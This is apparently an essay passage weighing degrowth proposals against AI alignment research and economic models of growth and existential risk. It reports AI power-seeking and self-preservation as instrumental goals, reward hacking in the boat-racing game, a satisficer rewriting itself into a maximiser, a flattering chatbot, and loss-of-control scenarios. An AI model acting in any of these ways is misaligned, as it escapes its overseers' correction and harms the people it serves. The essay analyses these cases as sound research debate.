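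The most worrying way an AI could come to pursue growth has little to do with the economy. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that AI agents are likely to develop dangerous instrumental goals whatever their original goal was. An instrumental goal is one that helps achieve another goal, and power and self-preservation help with almost any goal. An agent whose only goal was to prove theorems could still seek more and more computers, which from the outside would look much like the pursuit of endless growth. O'Neill and colleagues use Bostrom's example of an AI whose only objective is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. A planner in a state-run economy could give an AI that objective as easily as a company owner could.

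O'Neill and colleagues suggest converting the core AI laboratories into nonprofits with collective ownership, or placing AI research in a national or international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Such a laboratory would still have to give its AI systems goals, and this can go wrong in two ways regardless of who owns the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues trace goal misspecification, in which an AI pursues a goal in a way that nobody intended, to the difficulty of defining unacceptable behaviour precisely, which they compare to drafting a law without loopholes. They add that an AI can learn the wrong goal even from a perfect specification, if the wrong goal happens to produce the right behaviour during training.

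An AI can pursue a score at the expense of its intended task even when its developers aren't trying to sell anything. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2016 it published an article by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark about a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in one spot, hitting the same targets again and again, and never finished the race. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a technical paper on faulty rewards, cites the article.

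Ownership could still affect how a laboratory responds to such failures. Without a target for daily users, OpenAI might have held HH back when its testers had doubts. But a nonprofit may not stay one, and OpenAI adopted a new for-profit structure in October 2025. O'Neill and colleagues could fairly cite this as support for their argument, since a laboratory that needs billions of dollars from investors must offer them a return. The strong claim is still wrong about how developers train AI today. A growth economy affects how carefully they work and what they ask AI to do, but the alignment problem would exist without one.

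### Satisficing and the Doughnut

Besides economic reform, O'Neill and colleagues propose two changes to AI itself. Their table of policies responds to the alignment problem by recommending systems that satisfice rather than maximize, and tools rather than agents.

To satisfice is to look for an option that is good enough. O'Neill and colleagues define it more strictly, as meeting several thresholds at once, where doing well on one can't make up for missing another, without pushing any single objective to an extreme. Their main example is the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring is a social foundation, a minimum for each of several needs such as health, education and energy. Its outer ring is an ecological ceiling, a maximum for each of several pressures such as climate change and water use. An economy is in the safe and just space between the rings if it meets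 every minimum and stays under every maximum.

The diagram can also show trade-offs that a single total would hide. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Neill and colleagues, AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. It also reduces nutrient pollution and land conversion but increases climate change and water use.

Suppose that an AI has to choose a plan for a town. At least 95% of households must have adequate heating, and the town may use at most 100% of its sustainable water supply. The figures are invented:

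| Plan | Economic output | Households with adequate heating | Share of sustainable water used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 98% | 90% |
| B | 140 | 96% | 99% |
| C | 200 | 85% | 150% |

An AI that maximised output would choose plan C. A satisficer would accept either A or B but reject C, because no amount of extra output makes up for cold homes or an empty reservoir.

The rule gives no way to choose between A and B. If the AI breaks the tie by output, it picks B, and a small error in measuring the water could then put the town over its limit. The AI would also still be a maximiser, but with constraints. O'Neill and colleagues say that satisficing means more than stopping once every minimum is met, but they give no rule for choosing among plans that pass.

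The thresholds also have to cover everything that matters. A fourth plan might satisfy both limits but bury toxic waste beside a school, and the AI would accept it because nobody had set a threshold for waste. The full Doughnut has many more thresholds, so it leaves fewer gaps. O'Neill and colleagues reasonably find it harder to imagine a paperclip disaster from an AI told to get everyone into the Doughnut than from one told to maximise GDP. But someone still has to choose the thresholds, so the problem of specifying goals remains.

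### Whether a satisficer would stay one

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a short post on LessWrong, questions whether satisficing would make a powerful AI safe at all. Armstrong imagines an AI that wants paperclips and is content once it expects to have nine. It could meet the target by working out a suitable plan, but it could also rewrite itself as a maximiser, because:

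**E(U, if an agent maximising U exists) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisficing U exists)**

U is whatever the AI values, here the number of paperclips, and E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes. A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected value, while a satisficer sometimes settles for less, so on average the maximiser does at least as well. If rewriting itself into a maximiser is easier than devising a complicated plan, the satisficer has a reason to do so.

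A commenter on the post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. A game show begins with a coin toss. If the AI loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it turns those down, it gets 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below its target. A maximiser would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets the target, so the AI rewrites itself as a maximiser before the coin lands.

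This argument works only if the AI values the tenth paperclip. If it places no value on anything above nine, it expects 8.5 whether it changes or not. Armstrong accepts this but considers such an AI to be already a maximiser of a quantity with an upper limit. It would have no use for more than nine paperclips, but it might go to enormous trouble to make sure it had nine.

Another commenter came close to O'Neill and colleagues' definition, suggesting that an AI with several targets might not want to maximise, because getting as much as possible of one thing could ruin its chances with another. Armstrong replied that several thresholds reduce to one if each plan is scored by the smallest margin by which it clears any of them. In the example of the town, plan A scores 3, plan B scores 1 and plan C scores −50. An AI that needs only a score above zero is an ordinary satisficer, and the original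 argument applies to it.

Armstrong is right about the logic, but the result is much less alarming than a paperclip maximiser. An AI that maximised the smallest margin would choose plan A, the most cautious of the three. It would become dangerous if it went to extremes to widen that margin, for example by seizing the reservoir to stop people wasting water. The objection also concerns an AI that can rewrite itself or build a successor. It is not an argument against governments using the Doughnut to decide what AI is for, which is a large part of how O'Neill and colleagues want the Doughnut to be used.

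### Quantilizers as a repair

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different way to stop an AI from going to extremes. Her quantilizer starts from a range of actions that people have some reason to trust, such as the plans a competent human might propose, each with the probability that the human would propose it. The AI ranks them by expected value, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact definition, in which every action above the cutoff has the probability

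**Q(x) = P(x)/q**

where P(x) is its probability in the trusted range. The AI can therefore never be more than 1/q times as likely as the human to take any particular action.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and the one that looks best would be a disaster. A maximiser picks it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 plans that look best, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing the disastrous one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

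The remaining risk adds up with repeated use. If the AI made 100 independent choices of this kind, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%, compared with about 10% for the human. *Embedded Agency* also asks where the trusted range of actions would come from, which is hard to answer if people want a superintelligence to do things no human has done.

A quantilizer also performs worse, because it usually passes over the plan with the highest expected value. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that optimising less strongly would reduce performance significantly, so the safeguard is unlikely to be worth the loss. Companies that compete on performance have a reason to leave out a safeguard that makes their product worse, and a rule that bound all of them would remove that reason. This would have been a better argument for O'Neill and colleagues to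 make than the claim about training AI to pursue growth.

Other researchers have come closer to satisficing as O'Neill and colleagues define it. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a post on the EA Forum, introduces algorithms that try to make the expected value of some variable equal a given target. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) deals with several criteria at once. O'Neill and colleagues discuss neither this work nor the objections to satisficing, although doing so would help them turn the Doughnut from a diagram into an instruction a machine could follow.

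### Tool AI and agentic AI

O'Neill and colleagues base their preference for tools on Illich's contrast between convivial tools and tools that make people dependent. Illich also wrote about radical monopolies, in which a product reshapes life so much that people can hardly manage without it, as with cars in a city built for driving. O'Neill and colleagues argue that AI can be convivial when it is a specialised system that people use to solve a particular problem, but not when it makes decisions for them.

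This does not quite match Illich's distinction. The flattering version of ChatGPT was mostly a tool in this sense, since it answered questions and left people to act, yet some of its users came to depend on it for many hours a day. A thermostat acts on its own without making anyone less free. Whether a system acts is a separate question from whether people become dependent on it, so a policy that favoured tools would not by itself prevent dependence.

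The safety argument for tools is stronger. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. The system could answer as if it did not exist, to prevent its forecasts from influencing the events they describe, such as an election. Bengio and colleagues want it to speed up research, help people build smarter AI safely, and act as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

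The guardrail would be useful only if other people kept building agents, so Bengio and colleagues evidently expect that some will. Their case also does not depend on post-growth economics. A Scientist AI that sped up research would probably raise GDP, and a strong supporter of growth could favour it for that reason.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer popular with rationalists, doubts that people would settle for tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that agents have an economic advantage because customers want results more than advice, and because the human who checks a tool's suggestions slows everything down. If the human accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. Human checking may eventually do more harm than good. In chess tournaments that allowed people to use computers, players at first chose most of the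 moves themselves, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

Branwen adds that agents will be more intelligent than tools, since a system that can choose what to study and what to try learns faster than one that takes whatever data it gets. AlphaGo, the Go program, reached a professional level by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Tools may also lead to agents more directly. Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) points out that if someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan within their resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

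Branwen accepts that law or fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. He also lists a dissenting work by Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that specialised tools would win economically. The industry has so far moved in Branwen's direction. Bengio and colleagues say the leading companies are now focused on building general-purpose agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes this to business sense and user demand.

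Branwen's argument supports O'Neill and colleagues' view that economic pressure influences which kind of AI companies build. It also means that recommending tools will achieve little unless a rule binds every competitor. A post-growth economy might remove some of the pressure, since fewer companies would be racing to expand, but much of the demand for AI that acts on its own would remain. O'Neill and colleagues want AI to take over data entry, routine logistics and dangerous work so that people can do the jobs they enjoy. AI that only gives advice cannot do dangerous work such as clearing a minefield, and if a clerk has to approve every line of data entry, it saves the clerk little work.

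## Whether slower growth would lower the risk from AI

Pueyo and O'Neill and colleagues worry about what a competitive, growing economy would do with AI, or would make AI do. Yudkowsky's worry in 2013 was that if safe AI takes longer to work out than dangerous AI takes to build, anything that speeds up both makes a disaster more likely. Economists have since modelled how growth affects existential risk, but in the best-known model, faster growth usually makes humanity safer over the whole future.

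### Yudkowsky's argument about research in sequence

Yudkowsky thought the most likely way to fail was to run out of time to finish a long chain of theoretical research. Researchers would need to work out how an AI can keep improving itself without losing its original goals, and perhaps also how to give it the right goals to begin with. He expected this work to resemble mathematics, where each insight depends on the one before, so extra people help only a little. AI that is merely powerful is easier to develop in parallel, because many teams can try different designs at once, and it gains more from faster computers. A richer world has more teams and more computers, so he concluded that growth speeds up dangerous AI more than it speeds up safety research.

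This example uses invented numbers. Building dangerous AI takes 40 times the effort the world puts in this year, and any number of teams can share the work. Making AI safe takes 20 years, however many people work on it, because the steps must be done in order. Effort on AI grows at the same rate as the economy.

| Growth per year | Dangerous AI arrives after | Safety research finishes after | Time to spare |
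|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 2% | 29.7 years | 20 years | 9.7 years |
| 4% | 24.4 years | 20 years | 4.4 years |
| 8% | 18.6 years | 20 years | None (1.4 years late) |

Going from 2% to 4% growth removes more than half of the spare time, and at 8% the dangerous AI comes first.

Slower growth changes the order here only because safety research gains nothing from growth. If safety research instead took 20 times this year's effort, shared out in the same way, it would take 17 years at 2% growth, 15 years at 4% and 12.4 years at 8%. It would finish first at any growth rate, because capability research takes 40 times this year's effort. Faster growth would only shorten the gap in years. If safety research took 50 times this year's effort, it would always finish last, and slower growth would only postpone the disaster. Slower growth therefore changes which finishes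 first only if safety research benefits less from growth than capability research does.

Yudkowsky asked whether a good person should avoid chances to speed up economic growth, and he admitted to feeling inhibited about publishing his own ideas for speeding it up. He did not suggest campaigning to slow the world economy, which he thought would achieve very little and might be risky.

### The objections from Paul Christiano and others

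Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, gave the most forceful reply. He said Yudkowsky's conclusion required a long list of claims to all be true. He would not give any of them more than a 50% chance, and he put the chance that all were true below 1%. Even if they were, he thought the harm from growth would be small.

Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, even one that has already happened, such as a moon landing. He gave his own odds for the steps he accepted: between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 that the long-run future depends on a self-improving AI, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that safety needs insights that a crowd of researchers cannot reach much faster, and at least 10 to 1 that growth today matters mainly through its effect on AI research. He did not combine these odds, but together they put the probability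 that all three claims are true somewhere between 50% and 66%.

Such a large gap is hard to explain by the number of steps alone. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to improve itself so quickly that the rest of the world would have no time to react. In that case, little would matter except how far safety theory had progressed. Christiano thought this unlikely. If AI develops more gradually, wars, education and the quality of government also affect how well people handle it, and growth affects all of those.

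Christiano also argued that growth helps because it speeds up most of what people are trying to do, including science, education and better government. It speeds up wars and accidents by less, and natural disasters not at all. If a major war breaks out every 50 years on average and some dangerous technology is 100 years away, people should expect two wars before it arrives. If growth brings the technology forward to 50 years from now, they should expect only one, so the world would face the technology after fewer setbacks.

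Yudkowsky asked how, specifically, this would lead to a better decision about AI. Christiano's examples were rather general: somebody correctly chooses not to run an AI yet, or notices that a line of research is unsafe. But Yudkowsky conceded that growth probably has many good effects, which might together outweigh the bad one. He said the debate had made him question his conclusion but not reject it.

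He also asked people to imagine that the world had reached its present level of development ten years sooner, and to say whether safety research would now be in a better position. He insisted that the choice was not between today's world and a poorer one. His question is a good way to think about the speed of growth, but it does not cover degrowth, whose advocates also have to consider whether a society with a smaller economy would make wiser decisions about AI.

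Several other commenters thought stagnation would make politics less cautious. One expected people in a slump to take more technological risks to try to restore growth, and to be less willing to listen to dissenters or fund them. Another pointed out that a cold war could slow growth while increasing spending on military research. Nobody offered data, and a planned reduction that protected people's incomes might cause less resentment than a slump. One suggestion that fits degrowth well was that there is no reason to slow growth in the poorest countries, because they do little AI research and their growth does little to speed it up.

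Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought growth would have the opposite effect. If the population is stable, growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher with better tools and less time lost in traffic can complete in one career a sequence of work that would otherwise have taken several. In the example above, growth could therefore also shorten the 20 years of safety research.

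Grace's argument works only if growth speeds up the slow part of research. She acknowledged that growth might speed up many things without speeding up thought. Saving an hour in traffic, for example, does not make anyone think faster. The argument has become more plausible since 2013 because AI now helps with research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports Amodei's view that current AI models have greatly increased what safety researchers can get done. But the same models also speed up capability research, so the race depends on whether safety or capability research gains more.

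### Housing, immigration and cheap energy

*Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*, a 2022 LessWrong post, applied Yudkowsky's reasoning to easier immigration for skilled workers, denser and cheaper housing near San Francisco, and abundant nuclear and renewable energy. The "valley" is the possibility that a somewhat better-governed society would be in more danger than a badly governed one, because it would build powerful AI sooner but not yet be wise enough to build it safely.

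According to the post, these policies would make AI arrive sooner by bringing more talented people to the technology industry, making experiments cheaper to run and increasing investment. Safety research would also speed up, but not by enough to make up for the lost time. If the risk from AI outweighs everything else, people worried about AI should stop supporting these policies and perhaps oppose them. The author found this conclusion distasteful but was not much impressed by the arguments against it.

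One argument is that growth policies matter to the risk from AI only if powerful AI arrives in the medium term. If it is only a few years away, a housing reform will come too late to affect it. If it is many decades away, safety researchers have plenty of time, and slowing growth would make people suffer needless stagnation in the meantime.

The post also notes that bringing more clever people together might help safety research a good deal, whereas cheap energy mainly helps people run large experiments, which probably advance capability more than safety. This is a reason to look at what is growing rather than at growth as a whole. A government could let people build apartments near San Francisco while limiting the electricity that AI companies may use for training. This would be a mild AI pause and would have little to do with degrowth.

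### Models in which the whole economy grows

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress across the board usually makes an existential catastrophe less likely. They work with a hazard rate, written δ, which is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened so far. In their simplest model it depends only on A, the level of technology. Humanity's chance of surviving in the long run is

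**S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(A) · (1/Ȧ) dA**

Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level of technology. Total risk, X, is the danger at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels.

For example, imagine that the world faces a hazard of 0.1% a year for the next 50 years, then 0.3% a year for another 50, and then becomes safe because of better technology. These numbers are invented too:

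| Speed of progress | Years in danger | Total risk X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Twice as fast | 50 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Half as fast | 200 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Stopped today | No end | Rises without limit | Falls towards zero |

State risk is danger that comes from the state the world is in, such as the danger from nuclear weapons. If progress stopped today, the weapons would still exist, and with enough time someone would probably use them.

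The example assumes that the danger eventually ends, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect this. In a second model, people can give up some consumption to make themselves safer:

**C = A·x and δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β**

C is consumption, and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. If x is 0.9, they are giving up 10% for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for a system to detect pandemics. The constants δ̄, α and β determine how dangerous technology is and how well such sacrifices work. As people get richer, extra consumption means less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up a larger share of their consumption for safety. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as a country grows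 richer.

The risk falls fast enough only if the value people place on extra consumption drops steeply as they consume more. Economists measure how steeply it drops with a number called γ. If γ is greater than 1, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely, and if it is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

In a simulation with γ at 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a current hazard of about 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-run survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises this by only about 0.7 percentage points, and standing still for ten years would lower it by only about 0.6 points. A ten-year delay would be worth more than the leap if it let researchers make AI safe enough to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point.

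In this model, degrowth would increase the risk if it slowed technology, because humanity would spend longer at each dangerous level, but it would reduce the risk if people gave up consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the word "degrowth" only for an extreme case, in which safety measures work so poorly that people could avoid a catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero. They say that this "would amount to the destruction of civilization by other means". Actual degrowth proposals are far milder, but a general cut in consumption that ignored dangerous technologies would not necessarily make people safer.

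### When the danger comes from progress itself

The danger that somebody will build a superintelligence and lose control of it comes from taking a new step, so it is better described as what economists call transition risk than as state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add transition risk to their model by letting the yearly hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of years needed for the same progress, so with safety policy fixed, total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). Total risk halves if ζ is 0 and doubles if ζ is 2. It stays the same if ζ is 1, because each step then carries the same danger whenever people take it.

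When ζ is 1, stopping growth lowers the risk but slowing it does not, just as waiting an hour between pulls of the trigger does not make Russian roulette safer. People who want to lower this kind of risk by slowing growth therefore need a further reason to think that slower steps are safer.

Yudkowsky argued that safety research has to be done in sequence, which takes time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a similar example of uneven progress, in which technology gets more dangerous as it advances, while protection improves with time, whatever the economy does. In that example, humanity has some chance of surviving forever if technology grows slowly enough, but catastrophe is certain if it grows too fast. Their main result assumes that growth speeds everything up equally, and they say it does not apply otherwise. They and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about logic than about whether safety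 would keep up.

Safety policy also changes the result. If governments respond to danger in the best possible way, and have already begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

**ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)**

With the values from the simulation, faster progress would increase the risk only if ζ were above 5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the effect, so this result supports growth less strongly than it seems to. The formula assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. It fits less well if every laboratory needs its own safety equipment, or every new AI model needs its own tests.

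Governments may not respond well either. In a 2019 forum thread, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, an effective altruist who writes on existential risk, objected to an early version of the model. He argued that countries spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear falling behind their rivals, and that getting richer does not reduce this fear. The United States, for example, did not give up its nuclear weapons when it became wealthy. If Shulman is right, changing how countries and firms compete would reduce the risk more reliably than making them richer or poorer.

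According to a forum summary of his *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected instead that the early model treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the later model answers this objection because its hazard depends directly on technology.

They also warn against reading their result as a case against regulation, since growth lowers risk in their model largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. They oppose a general slowdown in technology but support well-targeted safety measures that do little to hold back progress elsewhere. Such measures could include an AI pause but not a cap on national output. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious lesson from the same line of research. It argues that, other things being equal,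 safety deserves more weight than faster growth because societies tend to care more about safety as they grow richer.

In the abstract of a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the growth rate which minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) turns this into advice for executives, telling them that risk "is outrun". But it also quotes a more qualified passage from the new version, which says that if hazards rise more than in proportion to the speed of experiments, there can be a safest speed, and going faster adds risk. Some growth is still safer than none as long as existing technology poses any danger.

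Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is less hopeful about growth. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) They assume that in an economy transformed by AI, the danger of extinction rises with total consumption. In one version, the yearly hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. Even with this assumption, which they consider conservative, they warn sharply about existential risk.

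An invented example shows what such a rule implies for slower growth. The hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each doubling:

| Growth per year | Chance of surviving 70 years | Doublings by then | Chance of surviving until the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93% | 2 | 18% |
| 10% | 70% | 10 | 70% |

People alive today are much safer with slow growth. But if the economy is going to double ten times anyway, fast growth is safer, because slow growth takes about 350 years to reach that size and people face danger throughout. Slower growth clearly helps only if people use the extra time to find protection, or stop growth before consumption reaches dangerous levels. The second possibility is the best argument for post-growth that models of this kind offer, since it favours limiting consumption over merely slowing its growth.

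Growiec and Prettner accept Trammell and Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a richer society might reduce the risk by spending more on safety, but they say this could fail if a powerful AI's values become fixed before people realise that rising consumption is endangering them. The AI may then underestimate the danger and nobody may act on it, so the added wealth would come too late to help.

### How much risk AI's benefits could justify

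Other models concern AI alone. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use an AI that makes people much richer but might kill everyone. In his simple model, AI raises consumption by g = 10% for each year of use, with a chance of extinction of δ = 1%. He admits that these risk figures are made up. People should keep using the AI until

**v(c) = g/δ**

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Another year of AI costs a 1% chance of losing something worth 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and brings a gain of 10%. It is worth it. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and when v reaches 10 they should stop.

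How soon that happens depends on γ, the same measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption brings the same benefit however rich people already are, and v rises slowly:

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Few people would expect a standard economic model to imply that people should accept a one in three chance of extinction, and Jones aims partly to show how much the result depends on this one assumption. The result also depends on the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss from the first year of AI is 12% and the gain is only 10%, so people should not use the AI at all, whichever value of γ is right.

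When γ is 2 or more, consumption can improve life only up to a limit. With γ at 2, Jones values a year of life today at 6 units and a year with infinite consumption at 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven. This has something in common with the post-growth view that more income does little for people who already have enough. Jones adds that poor people have more reason to accept the risk because they would gain more from extra consumption.

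Longer lives are an exception, because the value of extra years does not fade the way the value of extra goods does. If AI cured diseases, a person who expects to live another 40 years might instead live another 80. If she cared only about her own lifespan, she would break even at a 50% risk of immediate death from AI. Jones finds that such gains can make large existential risks acceptable even to people who give the distant future nearly as much weight as the present.

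Jones's model addresses how far to develop AI before stopping. In the model, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that the speed of development before the stopping point does not affect total risk. The model therefore supports stopping at some point more than slowing down. Tom Houlden's extension of it for effective altruists, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, does consider pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code and said that in the corrected results a pause is worthwhile in some cases where the original results showed it was not.

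### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers what people alive now would lose if superintelligence were delayed. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ageing and disease, which a superintelligence might cure.

Bostrom's simplest model can justify launching a superintelligence even at an enormous risk, because the potential gain in life expectancy is so large. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. Launching it would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%. His other models add progress in safety, a preference for benefits that come soon, and the possibility that a person's thousandth year is worth less than her fiftieth. He still concludes that even high probabilities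 of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

Bostrom argues in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) that, under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A pause can be worthwhile even if only people alive today count. Suppose that 1% of them die in each year of delay, and that launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk to below about 19.2%. A pause is easiest to justify while safety research is improving quickly, and Bostrom evidently expects that to happen once researchers have an AGI to study.

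The conclusion depends heavily on counting only existing people. Someone who also cares about future generations would wait much longer for a small reduction in risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while delay would postpone a cure for ageing. Many people alive today also care what happens to their grandchildren. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to work out which timing would minimise existential risk but left this for future work. His paper therefore considers whether delay is worth the harm it causes, and leaves open whether delay makes a catastrophe less likely.

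*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying superintelligence gives people more time to work on alignment but also leaves them exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, that a superintelligence might prevent. Delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all the others combined, and to increase it if the risk from AI is small. For example, a ten-year delay that cuts AI risk from 20% to 15% is worthwhile even if the other dangers add 1 percentage point in the meantime. If AI risk started at only 1%, a delay that added that much risk could not lower the total.

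### Slowing AI while funding safety research

Gan's model shows most clearly what a pause on AI would need to achieve. It covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that this period would last 18 months at full speed. In one worked example, the group puts the risk of losing control at 75%.

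In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later system. The model includes both the danger of each step to a more capable system (step hazard) and the danger that builds up over the time spent with each system (state hazard). If a company only slows down, it takes the same steps but spends longer with each dangerous system, so total risk rises. Delay helps only if the company uses the time to learn how to make AI safer.

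Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a monthly risk limit close to 1% and a delay of no more than 12 months. Without any protection, the final AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet the limit, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. The regulator would have 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay, but the company would also need computing power to develop the AI.

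Gan proposes doing the safety research first. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so after waiting a year the company can repeat its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest can go to safety research or to customers. Under one version of this plan, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the regulator to keep both promises. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

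The fall from 75% to 8% should not be taken as a forecast, because the inputs are one group's judgments and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If the research were much less productive than Gan's minimum, no plan could keep both promises. The model represents the rival that might catch up only as the 12-month limit. But the reasoning explains why a pause on AI could be much more useful than a recession. During a pause, the company keeps its computers and uses them for safety work, whereas a recession might cut the safety team's budget along with everyone else's.

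### How much the economy's growth rate affects AI

Yudkowsky's argument links AI to the growth of the whole economy, but this link has weakened. According to research that Gan cites, the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. That is about a fourfold increase each year, while rich economies grow by a few percent. Two of Yudkowsky's commenters had already raised objections in 2013. One said that computing was an exception to the general stagnation, and the other said that research was such a small part of the world economy that almost anything could outweigh the effect of growth.

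If effort on AI quadruples every year, the 40 units in the earlier example take about 3.5 years instead of decades. If the economy grew two percentage points faster, and the yearly growth factor of AI effort rose by the same 2%, the date would come only about eleven days sooner. Sequential safety research that needed 20 years would finish far too late in either case.

A severe contraction would delay AI more than a mild slowdown, particularly if it frightened investors or left too little electricity for data centres. But it would do so by reducing the money, chips and power available to AI developers. A government could restrict these directly without also reducing the supply of houses and medicines, and could let safety researchers keep their computers. Slowing the whole economy is therefore a harmful and unreliable approach for someone whose only aim is more time to make AI safe. The case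 for degrowth has to rest mainly on its effects on people and the environment.

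## What the data say about growth, resource use and wellbeing

Statisticians have recorded GDP, emissions and life satisfaction for decades, so the environmental and social claims for degrowth are easier to check than claims about superintelligence. The data support some of the claims for degrowth well. But the data come from economies without advanced AI, and most of them have no bearing on whether people could keep such AI under control.

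### Whether rich countries can grow and cut emissions

In *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use*, Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 studies of past trends, selected from 11,609 references. They found that GDP had often grown faster than material use and greenhouse gas emissions, which is called relative decoupling. GDP had seldom kept growing for long while they fell, which is called absolute decoupling, although some industrialised countries had recently managed this for carbon dioxide. Even relative decoupling was unusual for useful exergy, roughly the energy that ends up doing a job, such as turning a wheel. Economies have saved fuel largely by wasting less of it before it does the job, and those savings shrink as there is less left to waste.

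Green growth is the view that an economy can keep growing while its environmental damage falls fast enough. Carbon dioxide is the most favourable case for it. A country can replace a coal plant with wind turbines and use as much electricity as before, but it still needs steel, copper and land. According to *Biodiversity policy beyond economic growth*, there is ample evidence that sustained absolute decoupling, in which resource use keeps falling while the economy grows, has not yet happened.

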